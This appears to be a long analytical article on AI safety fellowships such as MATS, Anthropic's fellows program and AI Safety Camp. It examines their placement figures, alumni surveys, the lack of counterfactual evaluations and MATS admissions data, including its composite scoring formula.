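MATS also puts the quality of people's work above titles, credentials and formal publications when hiring for its new residency, which takes up to 30 researchers a year. One track suits researchers who want a two-year staff post instead of a PhD or postdoc. Another is open to "MATS alumni temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", so evidently some people complete the fellowship and still can't work where they want to. MATS doesn't explain why, and the reason could as easily be a visa problem as a rejection.

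### Why hiring decisions may differ

Job adverts are partly meant to attract applicants. Anthropic urges people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, and a company that wants a large pool has good reason to play down formal requirements. Even when a PhD isn't required, a manager who sincerely considers candidates without one may still choose the finalist who has it when two seem equally good. If that happens often enough, people without PhDs will rarely get the job, even though the advert was accurate.

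When a post attracts many applications, even a manager who cares only about research ability may end up choosing by credentials during screening. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders of organizations and people who work in recruitment. One organization had 670 applications for a single post. Estimates of the time a reviewer spends on each application ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so reviewing 670 would take between six and 56 hours. Thirty seconds is enough time to see the name of a university or fellowship, but not to read a research project.

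AI makes it easy for applicants to produce a polished CV, which probably gives employers more reason to rely on something an outsider can confirm, such as a place at MATS or a mentor's recommendation. Recruiters described résumés that matched the job description too precisely to be authentic, and applicants who couldn't discuss their listed experience on a call.

Some of the screening had little to do with competence. Five of the seven people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to test a candidate's values but depended on how well the candidate knew the safety community. They asked about events attended and programs completed, and listened for the right vocabulary. Three organizations struggled to judge credentials from outside the field. The sample is small, and the job-seekers interviewed were mostly found through an earlier article on the same problem. Many had backgrounds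 in areas such as operations, law and communications, so their experience may not match that of a young machine-learning researcher. Still, the accounts from the hiring side are more believable because those interviewees had little to gain by admitting to such questions, which employers are unlikely to mention in job adverts.

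## Placement figures from programs and alumni profiles

Placement counts show whom employers hired, beyond what they say they want in adverts and interviews. Anthropic and MATS publish the main counts, usually in announcements inviting applications. Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* reports the earliest Anthropic figures, which the company posted on December 11, 2025. Since then, both organizations have changed what they count and which fellows they include.

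| Published | Source | Figure | Fellows covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Blockchain News, relaying Anthropic | 40% joined Anthropic full-time; 80% published papers | First cohort |
| For a January 2026 deadline | Anthropic | Over 40% received a full-time offer; over 80% produced papers | Previous cohorts |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | 25–50% received a full-time offer | Previous cohorts |
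| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety; over 65% published work | Past cohorts for hires; all fellows since early 2025 for publications |
| 2025 | MATS | 80% work in AI safety or security | Alumni who finished before 2025 |
| Around the end of 2025 | MATS | About 80% work in AI safety or security | All alumni |
| May 2026 | MATS | 80% work in AI safety or security | Alumni who finished before 2025 |
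| August 2026 | MATS | 75% work in AI safety or security | Alumni who finished before 2026 |

### Anthropic's hires from its own program

Anthropic's 40% comes from a pilot planned for ten to fifteen people, so if the company kept to that plan, it hired four to six of them. The autumn 2026 figure of 35% covers many more people and is a better guide. If all of the roughly 200 fellows had finished by then, 35% would be about 70 hires. The real number is probably lower, because the cohort that started in July 2026 had not finished when Anthropic was taking applications for January.

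It is hard to tell whether the hiring rate has fallen, because Anthropic has switched between counting fellows who received an offer and counting those who joined. Its mid-2026 range of 25% to 50% suggests that some cohorts did about twice as well as others. Publications may have dropped from 80% to 65% partly because recent fellows have had less time to finish a paper. Larger cohorts may also have contributed, since a company that mentors dozens of people at a time can probably give each of them less attention than one that mentors a dozen.

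Whatever the exact rate, these hires result from a long job trial. The 35% shows that the fellowship is a good way into Anthropic, but not that other employers value it as a credential. That would depend on how many fellows other organizations hired, and Anthropic says only that it has supported "many more" into safety work elsewhere.

A lab-run fellowship might count against some of the people who complete it. Suppose that half of a hundred fellows are strong researchers, and that the lab hires 35 people, 30 of them strong. Only 20 of the remaining 65 are strong, or 31%, compared with 50% of the original group. An outside employer who knows how often Anthropic hires its fellows may wonder why it didn't hire this one. The reason can be innocent, such as a preference for working elsewhere, and a good reference or paper should resolve the doubt. MATS alumni face this question less, because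 nobody expects MATS to hire them.

The hiring rate also depends on how many people the company needs. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution around the start of 2026 that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size each year. The same fellows would presumably have received fewer offers during a hiring freeze.

Anthropic's newer tracks will make a single placement rate harder to interpret. Besides safety and security, USC Viterbi lists a track on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), which can make models either safer or just more capable. Anthropic's autumn figure covers fellows who joined to work on safety. If someone from the reinforcement learning track joins a team that improves Claude's coding, it's unclear whether the company would count that hire.

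The OpenAI pilot is still running and has no outcomes yet.

### MATS alumni at other organizations

MATS places nearly all its fellows with other organizations, so its figures are more relevant to portability. In 2025 MATS counted more than 200 alumni at organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, the think tank RAND, Redwood Research, and the AI testing organizations METR and Apollo Research. With such a wide range of employers, at least some must give weight to what a fellow did at MATS.

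But all eight are also on the list of places MATS drew its mentors from for summer 2026. If a Redwood researcher supervises a fellow for ten weeks and Redwood then hires her, she has been through a job trial much like an Anthropic fellow's, except that MATS organized it. Some of the 200 probably got their jobs this way. Others will have been hired by employers who had never met them, and those hires would show that the fellowship works as a portable credential. MATS doesn't separate the two groups, but it publishes the names of most alumni's mentors, so a patient researcher could probably do it.

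The definition of a placement is also loose. Kidd said that 80% of the 446 people who had been through MATS had gone on to "permanent jobs in AI safety", and that 98% were employed in some capacity. He then explained that some of the 80% were independent researchers living on grants. A grant is a good outcome for a young researcher, who has to persuade a funder to get one, but it usually runs out after a fixed period and comes without an employer.

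The share of MATS alumni working in safety fell from 80% to 75% when MATS added people who finished in 2025. If those people made up a third of the enlarged group and the share among older alumni stayed at 80%, only about 65% of the 2025 graduates would be in safety work. They have had less time to find a job, and some may have gone back to finish a degree. The job market may also have become harder. Kidd cited an estimate that the safety field was growing by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were rising by 40% to 70%. By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni, over 100 more than it had reported in May. If the number of jobs doesn't grow as fast as the number of alumni, the placement rate will fall even if each cohort is as good as the last.

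MATS has also reported in each version of its figures since 2025 that 10% of alumni co-founded AI safety startups. These founders provide little evidence of a credential's value to employers because they created their own jobs, though their investors and donors may have cared about the credential. Apollo Research, one of these startups, now employs MATS alumni and supplies mentors to the program.

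The MATS figures give some support to the idea that a fellowship can substitute for a degree. According to Kidd, about 15% of fellows already have a PhD and about 20% have no bachelor's degree. If earlier cohorts were roughly similar, at least 60 of every 100 alumni now work in safety and had no PhD when they arrived, even if every PhD holder found a safety job. Some of the 60 will have started a doctorate since, and others had years of engineering experience that employers may have valued more than the fellowship. But people who get into MATS clearly don't need a PhD to enter the field.

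### The 2024 extension cohort

MATS's report on its 2024 extension is less flattering and more detailed. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied to continue their research for four more months after the ten-week program. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, generally from a grantmaker. MATS had therefore selected the 36 twice, and when they finished in July 2024 they had more research experience than most fellows.

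About five months later, 18 of the 36 answered a follow-up survey. Eleven of them (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four more were doing some work related to it, and the other three (17%) had no paid work. Independent research was the most common occupation, with six people, followed by a PhD, with four. Only one person worked at a technical safety organization, although MATS reports that about 17% worked at established organizations of any kind. If all six independent researchers were among the eleven working full-time on AI safety, they made up more than half of that group.

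Half the cohort, 18 people, didn't answer. The true share working full-time on safety could be anywhere from 31%, if none of them were, to 81%, if all of them were. People who are doing well are usually more willing to fill in such surveys (MATS gives the same warning about its alumni survey of late 2025), so the 61% among respondents is more likely to be too high than too low.

Most of the fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company's safety team. MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded, although one person got a technical job outside safety at such a company. In an earlier survey at the end of the extension, most of the 16 respondents worried about their technical readiness and mentioned that top companies asked for three to five years of engineering experience. This fits what employers later told MATS about engineering jobs that fellows can't get. One person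 credited the program, writing that being hired by a safety organization "probably only happened because of MATS".

MATS called the unemployment a partial failure of its preparation. It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research to industry, and skill gaps. Three people are too few to support a rate, and the organizations that hire have grown considerably since 2024. Still, the cohort is a useful corrective because some fellows couldn't find work even after completing the longer version of the program with their mentors' support.

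Extensions have since become routine. In May 2026 MATS reported that over 80% of fellows received one. An employer therefore learns little from a fellow having received an extension, but may learn more if a fellow wanted one and didn't get it. Extensions also make the placement figures harder to interpret, because MATS doesn't say whether it counts fellows still on an extension as working in AI safety.

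### A dataset of 647 profiles

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the best outside check on the programs' own figures. Clay manually reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs that he thought could lead straight to a job: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Apart Labs, PIBBSS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Talos Network and Tarbell. Talos and Tarbell focus on finding their fellows jobs, and the others mostly on research.

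About a third of the profiles are of MATS fellows. The 218 that Clay found would be roughly half of the 446 the program counted at about the same time. The rest presumably don't use LinkedIn or don't list the fellowship there. People who left the field have less reason to list it, so the dataset probably overstates how committed alumni are to AI safety.

Of the 647, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. Some 12.4% had done one before the program Clay was looking at, and 11.1% had done one afterward. The programs differed considerably:

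| Program | Profiles | Earlier fellowship | Later fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay was surprised that ERA fellows so often went on to another program, because he considered ERA as prestigious as most of the others. He suggested that ERA was a feeder for the other programs. The number is small, at 17 people, but the gap between ERA and MATS is too wide to be due to chance. The gap also fits the ranking in the Effective Altruism Forum post on rejecting applicants, which placed ERA one stage before MATS.

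The most common pairs of programs were MATS and SPAR, and GovAI and ERA, with 13 people each. Nine people had done both MATS and AI Safety Camp, nine had done both GovAI and IAPS, and seven had done both MATS and ARENA. Technical and governance fellows seem to attend largely separate sets of programs. The true numbers are probably higher, because people are less likely to list a junior program on LinkedIn once they have done a more competitive one. For the same reason, more than 12.4% may have had an earlier fellowship.

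Clay thought it inefficient that over a tenth of fellows did another fellowship afterward. Some fellows do take a second one for the stipend because the first didn't get them a job. In the 2024 MATS survey, a few respondents wondered whether to join MATS again as their "best, realistic option". But somebody who goes from SPAR to MATS may be progressing as a student does from a bachelor's degree to a master's, which doesn't show that the bachelor's degree was worthless. One reader of Clay's post similarly argued that fellowships provide money and mentorship during a career change, which takes some people three months and others six.

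The low MATS figure may be misleading for another reason. MATS fellows who want more time can usually get an extension, which doesn't count as a new fellowship, while ERA fellows in the same position may have to apply to another program. Part of the difference between 6.9% and 20.2% may therefore come from how the programs are organized, so the gap doesn't show that MATS makes its fellows employable three times as reliably.

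Some fellows have held more than one fellowship, which suggests that a first one helps people get a second, although they might have won the second anyway. But seven in eight fellows listed no earlier fellowship. Even if some left one off their profiles, most of these programs seem to admit mainly newcomers. Lacking a fellowship may hurt people later, when they apply for research jobs, but it doesn't seem to keep them out of fellowships.

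Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment. When a reader asked how he had defined safety work, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". Readers found the figure surprisingly high, and he pointed out that MATS had reported a similar share. This is weak confirmation because a third of his profiles were MATS fellows.

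Another reader asked how many alumni worked at the companies building the most advanced AI, and in what roles. Clay roughly estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked there, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. Some of these 30 may still do work relevant to safety, and some people on safety teams may spend much of their time improving products. Someone who thinks these companies are the main source of the danger might not count a safety team job as a success either. The placement rate could therefore vary considerably depending on which jobs are counted as successes.

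### No comparison group

Even an accurate placement rate doesn't show how many fellows would have entered safety work without the program. Suppose that 75 of 100 fellows end up in safety work. The program changed ten careers if 65 of them would have done so anyway, and 50 careers if only 25 would have. MATS would publish the same 75% in both cases. Selection makes the program's effect especially hard to judge at MATS, where Kidd says that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average.

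Programs have little incentive to estimate what their fellows would have done anyway. They use their placement rates to attract applicants and donors, and such an estimate could only lower the numbers. Still, Clay reports that several people who run fellowships told him they badly wanted to know how much difference their program made. A grantmaker who replied to him found it puzzling to evaluate fellowships at all.

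The announcements don't cover applicants the programs rejected. If MATS rejected someone and Redwood hired her a month later, she isn't in any of these counts unless another of the programs accepted her. If there are many such people, the training and the credential each matter less than a rate of 75% or 80% suggests.

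## Alumni surveys and estimates of what would have happened otherwise

Programs that estimate their own effect usually do it by asking alumni. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control research and another 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The true share among everyone surveyed could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents did such work, to 90%, if all of them did.

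### Doctorates, jobs and papers in the 2024 survey

Those four cohorts make up only about a quarter of current MATS alumni. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of survey respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. Even if every PhD holder was working on alignment, 58% of respondents would have been doing so without a doctorate.

The survey gives less support to the idea that a fellowship gets people without a PhD hired. At least 29% of respondents, or about 21 people, had found a job or internship without a doctorate. This figure assumes that all the PhD holders were among the 49% with a job or internship. The real number was probably higher, since at least one PhD holder was instead in a postdoctoral post on an unrelated topic. Some of those without PhDs were working toward one. One had started graduate school at Oxford, and another was back at Imperial College London, trying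 to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. A third was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which is the clearest case of a job displacing a degree. Hubinger was a MATS mentor, so he may have already known this person's work.

Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. When MATS asked how the program had helped them get that far, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned "legible career capital", meaning achievements outsiders can recognize. Only 8% said it had not contributed.

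A few respondents described drawbacks to attending MATS. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. This could matter a lot to someone who wants an engineering job at one of the largest AI companies. Another feared that attending once would lower their chance of getting in again.

The most direct question about the counterfactual was about publications. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or after the program, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field shares its work. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. That figure combines people who were fairly sure with people who merely couldn't rule it out. Another 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more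 than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

Alumni can also credit several programs with the same result. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the program. AI Safety Camp's organizers also count two Apollo founders and four of its employees among their successes. The founders may have needed both programs, but a donor who added up the two programs' achievements would count Apollo twice. The same problem could arise with anyone who has done more than one fellowship, as about a fifth of the fellows in Christopher Clay's dataset have.

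In the survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come to MATS without a stipend, and this figure has attracted the most criticism. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programs by an evaluation specialist who is new to the field, treats it as possibly the survey's most significant finding. Laura Thomas-Walters argues that such motivated people are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be crediting its program with results that come from selecting them. Her warning is fair, but newcomers need more than motivation, and someone willing to work unpaid for ten weeks may still have had no mentor willing to supervise them. The answer shows that the stipend didn't affect these alumni's decision to attend, but not how much the rest of the program helped them.

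### What alumni credited in 2025

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and received 123 replies, with the heaviest representation from recent cohorts. It counted the ways in which they thought the program had helped them. Each can be read as a vote for training, for the credential or for the network:

| What alumni credited | Mentions | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 | Training |
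| A stronger résumé | 30 | Credential |
| Professional connections | 24 | Network |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 | Network |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 | Training |
| Other | 6 | |

On this reading, training and the network each received 45 mentions and the credential 30, but the categories overlap. A reference is partly a credential, and a résumé may be stronger because of a paper the fellow wrote rather than the program's name. Fellows gain skills, connections and references by taking part, whereas someone could list an offer from MATS on her résumé without attending. The counts are therefore modest evidence that completing a fellowship adds something beyond being admitted.

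MATS writes in its commentary that connections and résumés "dominate the list", but skills came first and connections third. The résumé, connections and reference together received more mentions than skills, but that total counts anyone who named all three of them three times. The results for type of employer look less reliable than the table of reasons. All 18 respondents from one of the newest cohorts are listed as working at a leading AI company, and 94% of the same people are listed as working at a safety organization, so MATS probably made a mistake when sorting the answers into categories.

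Even these answers are opinions about other people's decisions. Alumni know what they learned, but they don't see how an employer chooses between them and another finalist. A fellow might credit her résumé when the deciding factor was a conversation between her mentor and the hiring manager.

### What participants would otherwise have done

Fellows can probably say more reliably what they would have done with their summer than what career they would have had without the program. MATS asked its summer 2023 cohort of 60 fellows what they might have done that summer instead, and let them choose more than one answer. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who evaluated the program for MATS, report that 50% might have done independent research, 46% studied on their own and 41% worked at a tech company. Thirteen fellows, ten of them students, would probably have done research under a mentor elsewhere.

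Many of these fellows were evidently already trying to enter the field and mainly lacked supervision. One would have worked with the same mentor remotely, "in a much worse environment". Another would have been supporting research to make AI more capable, so MATS may have changed the direction of that fellow's work as well as its quality. Of the seventeen fellows who answered an optional question comparing MATS with their alternative, nine said they would have spent the time somewhat less usefully without it, and eight said much less usefully. They chose to answer and had just finished the program, so their answers are probably somewhat generous.

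At the end of the summer, 75% of the fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Presumably fewer would have done so if the fellowship were already an adequate substitute for academic qualifications.

A placement count can far exceed a program's effect, as an introductory AI alignment course from the nonprofit BlueDot Impact shows. BlueDot accepted 342 of 450 applicants in 2022, including 18 who were already working on AI safety. Two years later, it found that 123 of the 342 were working on AI safety more or less full-time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted such a career. The other 20 had expressed no interest in one, and BlueDot judged that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. At £440 per student, the course cost about £1,200 for each graduate working in AI safety, but about £7,500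 for each of those 20.

The figure of 20 is a rough estimate. Public interest in AI grew enormously between 2022 and 2024, and may have drawn some of the 20 into safety work even without the course. But some of the 85 who wanted to enter the field might never have done so on their own. BlueDot says the course helped them find good jobs sooner, which is a benefit, but a smaller one than a placement count implies.

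In a 2026 report on its five-week bootcamp, ARENA distinguishes participants' job outcomes from the course's effect on them more clearly than most programs do. Six of the 26 people who completed the course had full-time safety jobs lined up at the end, but all six had received their offers before it began. A reported placement rate of 23% would have been accurate, but the course could not have caused any of those placements. Participants thought they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the same material alone. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation, since the course wasn't that much faster than self-study.

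### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

Thomas-Walters found that only one of the 17 programs, AI Safety Camp, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research, a research consultancy, released the assessment in January 2024. Its lead author, Sam Holton, thought such a short program could do little to make existing researchers more productive, and therefore focused on how many new researchers the camp produced.

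Holton examined the publication records of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. Twenty-one first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project and its follow-up work. Holton then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, because they might well have published anyway. This left eight people, or 7.9% of the participants, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

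Arb also surveyed participants in every camp, but only 24 of about 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was not pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate is 1.6%. Holton estimated the rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence. Holton had expected a lower rate because the camp draws people who are already interested in the subject.

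The estimate could be too high or too low. Some participants with no research background might have entered the field anyway, and Holton had no group of rejected applicants to show how often that happens. But some of the 13 people Holton removed may have moved into safety because of the camp, despite their earlier experience. Publication is also an incomplete measure because some of the camp's teams do advocacy.

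Arb estimated that each new researcher cost $12,000 to $30,000, assuming 100 participants and annual spending of $60,000 to $300,000. That range pairs the lowest spending with the lowest success rate and the highest spending with the highest success rate. Other combinations give costs from $6,000 to $60,000. For comparison, grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many independent researchers, paid about $53,000 for a year of training. MATS has objected to this kind of comparison because a new researcher still needs a mentor, and it considers mentors scarcer than money. Arb accepts that more researchers would not help if funding were the constraint.

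The camp seems to have modest value as a credential. Fourteen of 20 respondents listed their camp project on later applications, but only two of them thought it was crucial to getting a grant or a job.

The organizers paid for the assessment, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Arb names one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp had produced. Leech and his co-director left the investigation to Holton, who had no connection with the camp, but they and the organizers could comment on the draft. These conflicts call for caution, though Arb did publish the unflattering 1.6%. In the discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an appeal for funds, one alumnus said the assessment mostly asked former participants what they had thought of the camp. This is true of the survey but not of the publication records, which provide the main estimate. The same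 person noted that the organizers' list of successes had omitted a grant to their team until they pointed it out, so the camp's own records may understate its results.

There appears to have been no outside evaluation since Arb's. The organizers count 43 jobs and ten new organizations among alumni but do not adjust for what those people would have done anyway. The camp has continued despite its money troubles and has run 11 editions. It sought up to $126,000 for the basic costs of a twelfth and promised to examine the research assumptions behind proposed projects more rigorously. If that budget paid for 100 participants and they became researchers at the rate Arb found, each new researcher would cost between $13,000 and $25,000.

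### Comparing applicants on either side of the admission line

Comparing the applicants a program only just admitted with those it only just rejected would give a better estimate. Clark and Martorell made this kind of comparison with students near the pass mark of an exit exam. Suppose a program scores all its applicants and admits the top 120. If 14 of the 20 lowest-scoring applicants it admitted and 10 of the 20 highest-scoring applicants it rejected are working in AI safety 18 months later, the program seems to have raised the chance of working in the field from 50% to 70%.

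Applicants just above the admission cutoff might do better than those just below it partly because they were slightly stronger to begin with. In a regression discontinuity design, the analyst plots outcomes against scores on both sides of the cutoff and measures the jump there, so a gradual improvement as scores rise doesn't count as an effect of the program. Thomas-Walters cites a 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt that used a near-miss comparison for research grants that, like fellowships, are awarded competitively to people early in their careers.

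The method suits fellowships because they already hold the scores and contact details. Researchers could often use LinkedIn and conference proceedings instead of a survey to find out who had entered the field and who had published. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time safety work 18 months after the decision as the main outcome, with publications second. Programs would need applicants' consent or another legitimate basis for using their data. One commenter added that programs should publicly register their definitions and methods before anyone sees the results, which would make it harder to choose whichever analysis looked best.

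The main difficulty is the small number of people. With 20 in each group, as in the example, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 50. If ten programs pooled their data, they would have 200 in each group, and the same result would narrow the range to a gain of about 11 to 29 points. However, pooling would make it impossible to say which programs worked best.

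MATS is harder to evaluate because each stream chooses its own fellows, so there is no single admission cutoff. The fairest comparison would be within each stream, between the last applicants to receive an offer and the first who didn't. But many of the rejected applicants might join another fellowship, in which case the study would measure the advantage of MATS over the next-best program. That would help MATS's donors but would not show what happens to people who get no fellowship.

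None of the 17 programs Thomas-Walters audited, including MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, has published a comparison with people it didn't admit. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training and was not among the 17, responded to the audit by promising to compare its next cohort with rejected applicants. Ryan Kidd said that MATS was working on a new analysis of its impact, and that Coefficient Giving, a large donor, had already investigated the program in detail without publishing the results. Employers and applicants can't learn anything from that investigation unless its results are published.

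Kidd also argued against a randomized trial, in which MATS would choose fellows by lot from its best applicants. He said the best mentors are volunteers who would not accept fellows chosen this way, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers long given how soon very powerful AI may arrive. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but Thomas-Walters pointed out that a study of past applicants would not change any cohort. Kidd's other argument was that MATS mainly aims to get people into safety careers faster, not to recruit those who would never have come. A near-miss study could measure this speedup too, by recording how many months each applicant took to find a first job.

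Another objection is that a few outstanding fellows may account for most of a program's value. A comparison at the admission line would leave them out because they were never close to rejection. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program's effect may be largest near the line. Neither side has the evidence to settle this. A near-miss study would be more useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether the program should exist.

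One commenter who favored awarding places by lottery proposed giving the losers a certificate showing that they had passed selection. This was meant to reduce unfairness, but it would also come close to separating the effect of the credential from that of the training. Both groups would have the same proof of selection, but only the winners would have the project, the mentor and the program's name. If the losers found jobs just as quickly, employers would evidently value only the selection.

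Even a convincing result from either kind of study could mislead, because a fellow who gets a job may have taken it from an equally good applicant. The fellow's career would change, but the field would have no more researchers than it would have had otherwise. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026, while the field is mainly short of senior people. Many fellows may therefore be displacing other applicants. A program could still be useful for screening applicants, as she agreed when a commenter raised the point. She proposes asking hiring managers, whenever they take on a fellow, who else was in the final group and whom they would have hired instead. None of the 17 programs has published such data.

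## Admissions data: who gets into MATS

An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions records, MATS (2026), shows how rejected applicants differed from successful ones when they applied. MATS has not published what happened to the rejected applicants afterwards. The analysis is publicly available online and dated May 10, 2026. It covers five cohorts, ending with the tenth, which started in June 2026. Its 31 short studies address questions such as whether references matter. It also gives advice on running autumn admissions, so it was probably written for MATS staff.

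A language model apparently wrote part of MATS's admissions analysis. The text refers to "project memory" and to CLAUDE.md, a file in which programmers leave instructions for Anthropic's Claude. Some of the commentary also contradicts the tables beside it. In *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the commentary says the best-scoring tenth of applicants in one track had a 60% to 70% chance of being approved by a stream. That would mean at least 100 approvals, but the table shows only 97 from the entire top fifth. Where the two disagree, the tables are more reliable, because software calculated them from the application records, while a language model can easily misstate numbers.

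The analysis's main figures, 126 offers for 2,203 applications (5.7%), fit what MATS says publicly. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS tells applicants that it accepts about 4% to 7% of them.

### From application to offer

Before 2026, each stream mostly reviewed its own applicants. For the summer cohort MATS assessed everyone centrally first. A language model screened the applications and removed those that clearly fell short of a minimum standard. MATS then graded the rest against written criteria, again with a language model, and sent the best on to the streams. Applicants chose which streams to apply to at that point, and each stream could set work tests or hold interviews before it listed the people it would accept. The analysis counts an applicant as ranked if at least one stream put them on its list. MATS's *How many applicants made it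 to each stage?* gives the numbers:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the language-model screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Reached a work test, an interview or a similar step with a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Nearly two-thirds of the applicants, 1,399 people, did not reach stream review, mostly because of grades from a language model. The streams then ranked about a quarter of the 804 who did. That fraction may be too high, because MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* counts 1,059 people at stream review and doesn't explain the difference. On the larger count, the streams ranked 18%.

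The 63 people who were ranked but received no offer went on a waiting list. They were a third of the applicants whom at least one stream would have accepted, and they missed out, at least at first, for lack of places. Only 108 of the 126 people with offers accepted, so some people on the waiting list may have taken the spare places. The rest have nothing from MATS to put on a CV, although mentors judged them good enough.

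The screening model also advised each stream on whether to advance or reject each applicant. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* credits the model with favoring 97.7% of the applicants whom streams later ranked. But the model recommended advancing in 91% of all cases, so it was likely to favor most of those applicants anyway. Its rejections were more informative, since streams ranked under 1% of the people it advised against, compared with 3% of those it favored. However, the streams saw this advice before they decided, and some may have followed it.

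Applicants could choose several tracks. The empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI models, had by far the most applicants, at 1,683, and 6.4% of them received offers. The share was 5.2% in theory, 3.8% in policy and strategy, and 2.2% in compute infrastructure.

Few other programs seem to publish an acceptance rate. According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, every fellowship turns away hundreds of people, and some turn away thousands. Introductory courses are much easier to get into. BlueDot accepted about three-quarters of its applicants in 2022, so an employer can learn little from someone's completion of its course about how they compared with other applicants.

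### The composite score

In the empirical track, most applicants reached the streams through a single number that MATS calls the composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS also multiplies the research skills score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the work of the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it is distant.

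Suppose a physics graduate scores 3 out of 4 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical execution score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.7. If her research was in an adjacent area, her research skills score is multiplied by 0.85, which gives 2.55. Her composite score is then 0.50 × 2.55 + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.67, a little above the average of 2.46 among empirical applicants who reached the streams.

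She would have scored 2.90 if the same research had been directly relevant and 2.30 if it had been distantly related. A perfect mark for machine-learning engineering would add 0.35, just over half of that 0.60 difference. She could therefore raise her score more with a small project in the right area than with months of engineering practice. Similarly, MATS advises prospective applicants to join research programs such as SPAR and publish their findings. A fellowship like that can help her get into MATS by changing what she has worked on, even if its name impresses nobody.

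MATS chose the weights by judgment. The analysis measures how well the score works by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1.0 means every ranked applicant scores above every unranked one.

Across the whole empirical track, the composite had an AUC of 0.82. This overstates how well it predicted the streams' rankings, because the composite decided which applicants reached the streams, and streams could rank only those. Among applicants who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.68, so given one ranked and one unranked applicant, the composite scored the ranked one higher about two times in three. Streams ranked 29% of the top fifth of the track by composite, 8% of the next fifth and 1% to 3% of each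 remaining fifth.

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tested other weights for the five skills in MATS's formula, using 480 applicants who had reached the streams. Equal weights gave an AUC of 0.675, against 0.674 for the official formula. A statistical model that chose the weights to match the streams' decisions reached 0.71, but it was probably tested on the same applicants it was fitted to, which would give it an advantage. The model gave mathematics more than three times its official weight and gave machine-learning engineering none. Mentors may care less about machine-learning engineering than MATS assumed, or the grades for it may overlap too much with those for the other skills.

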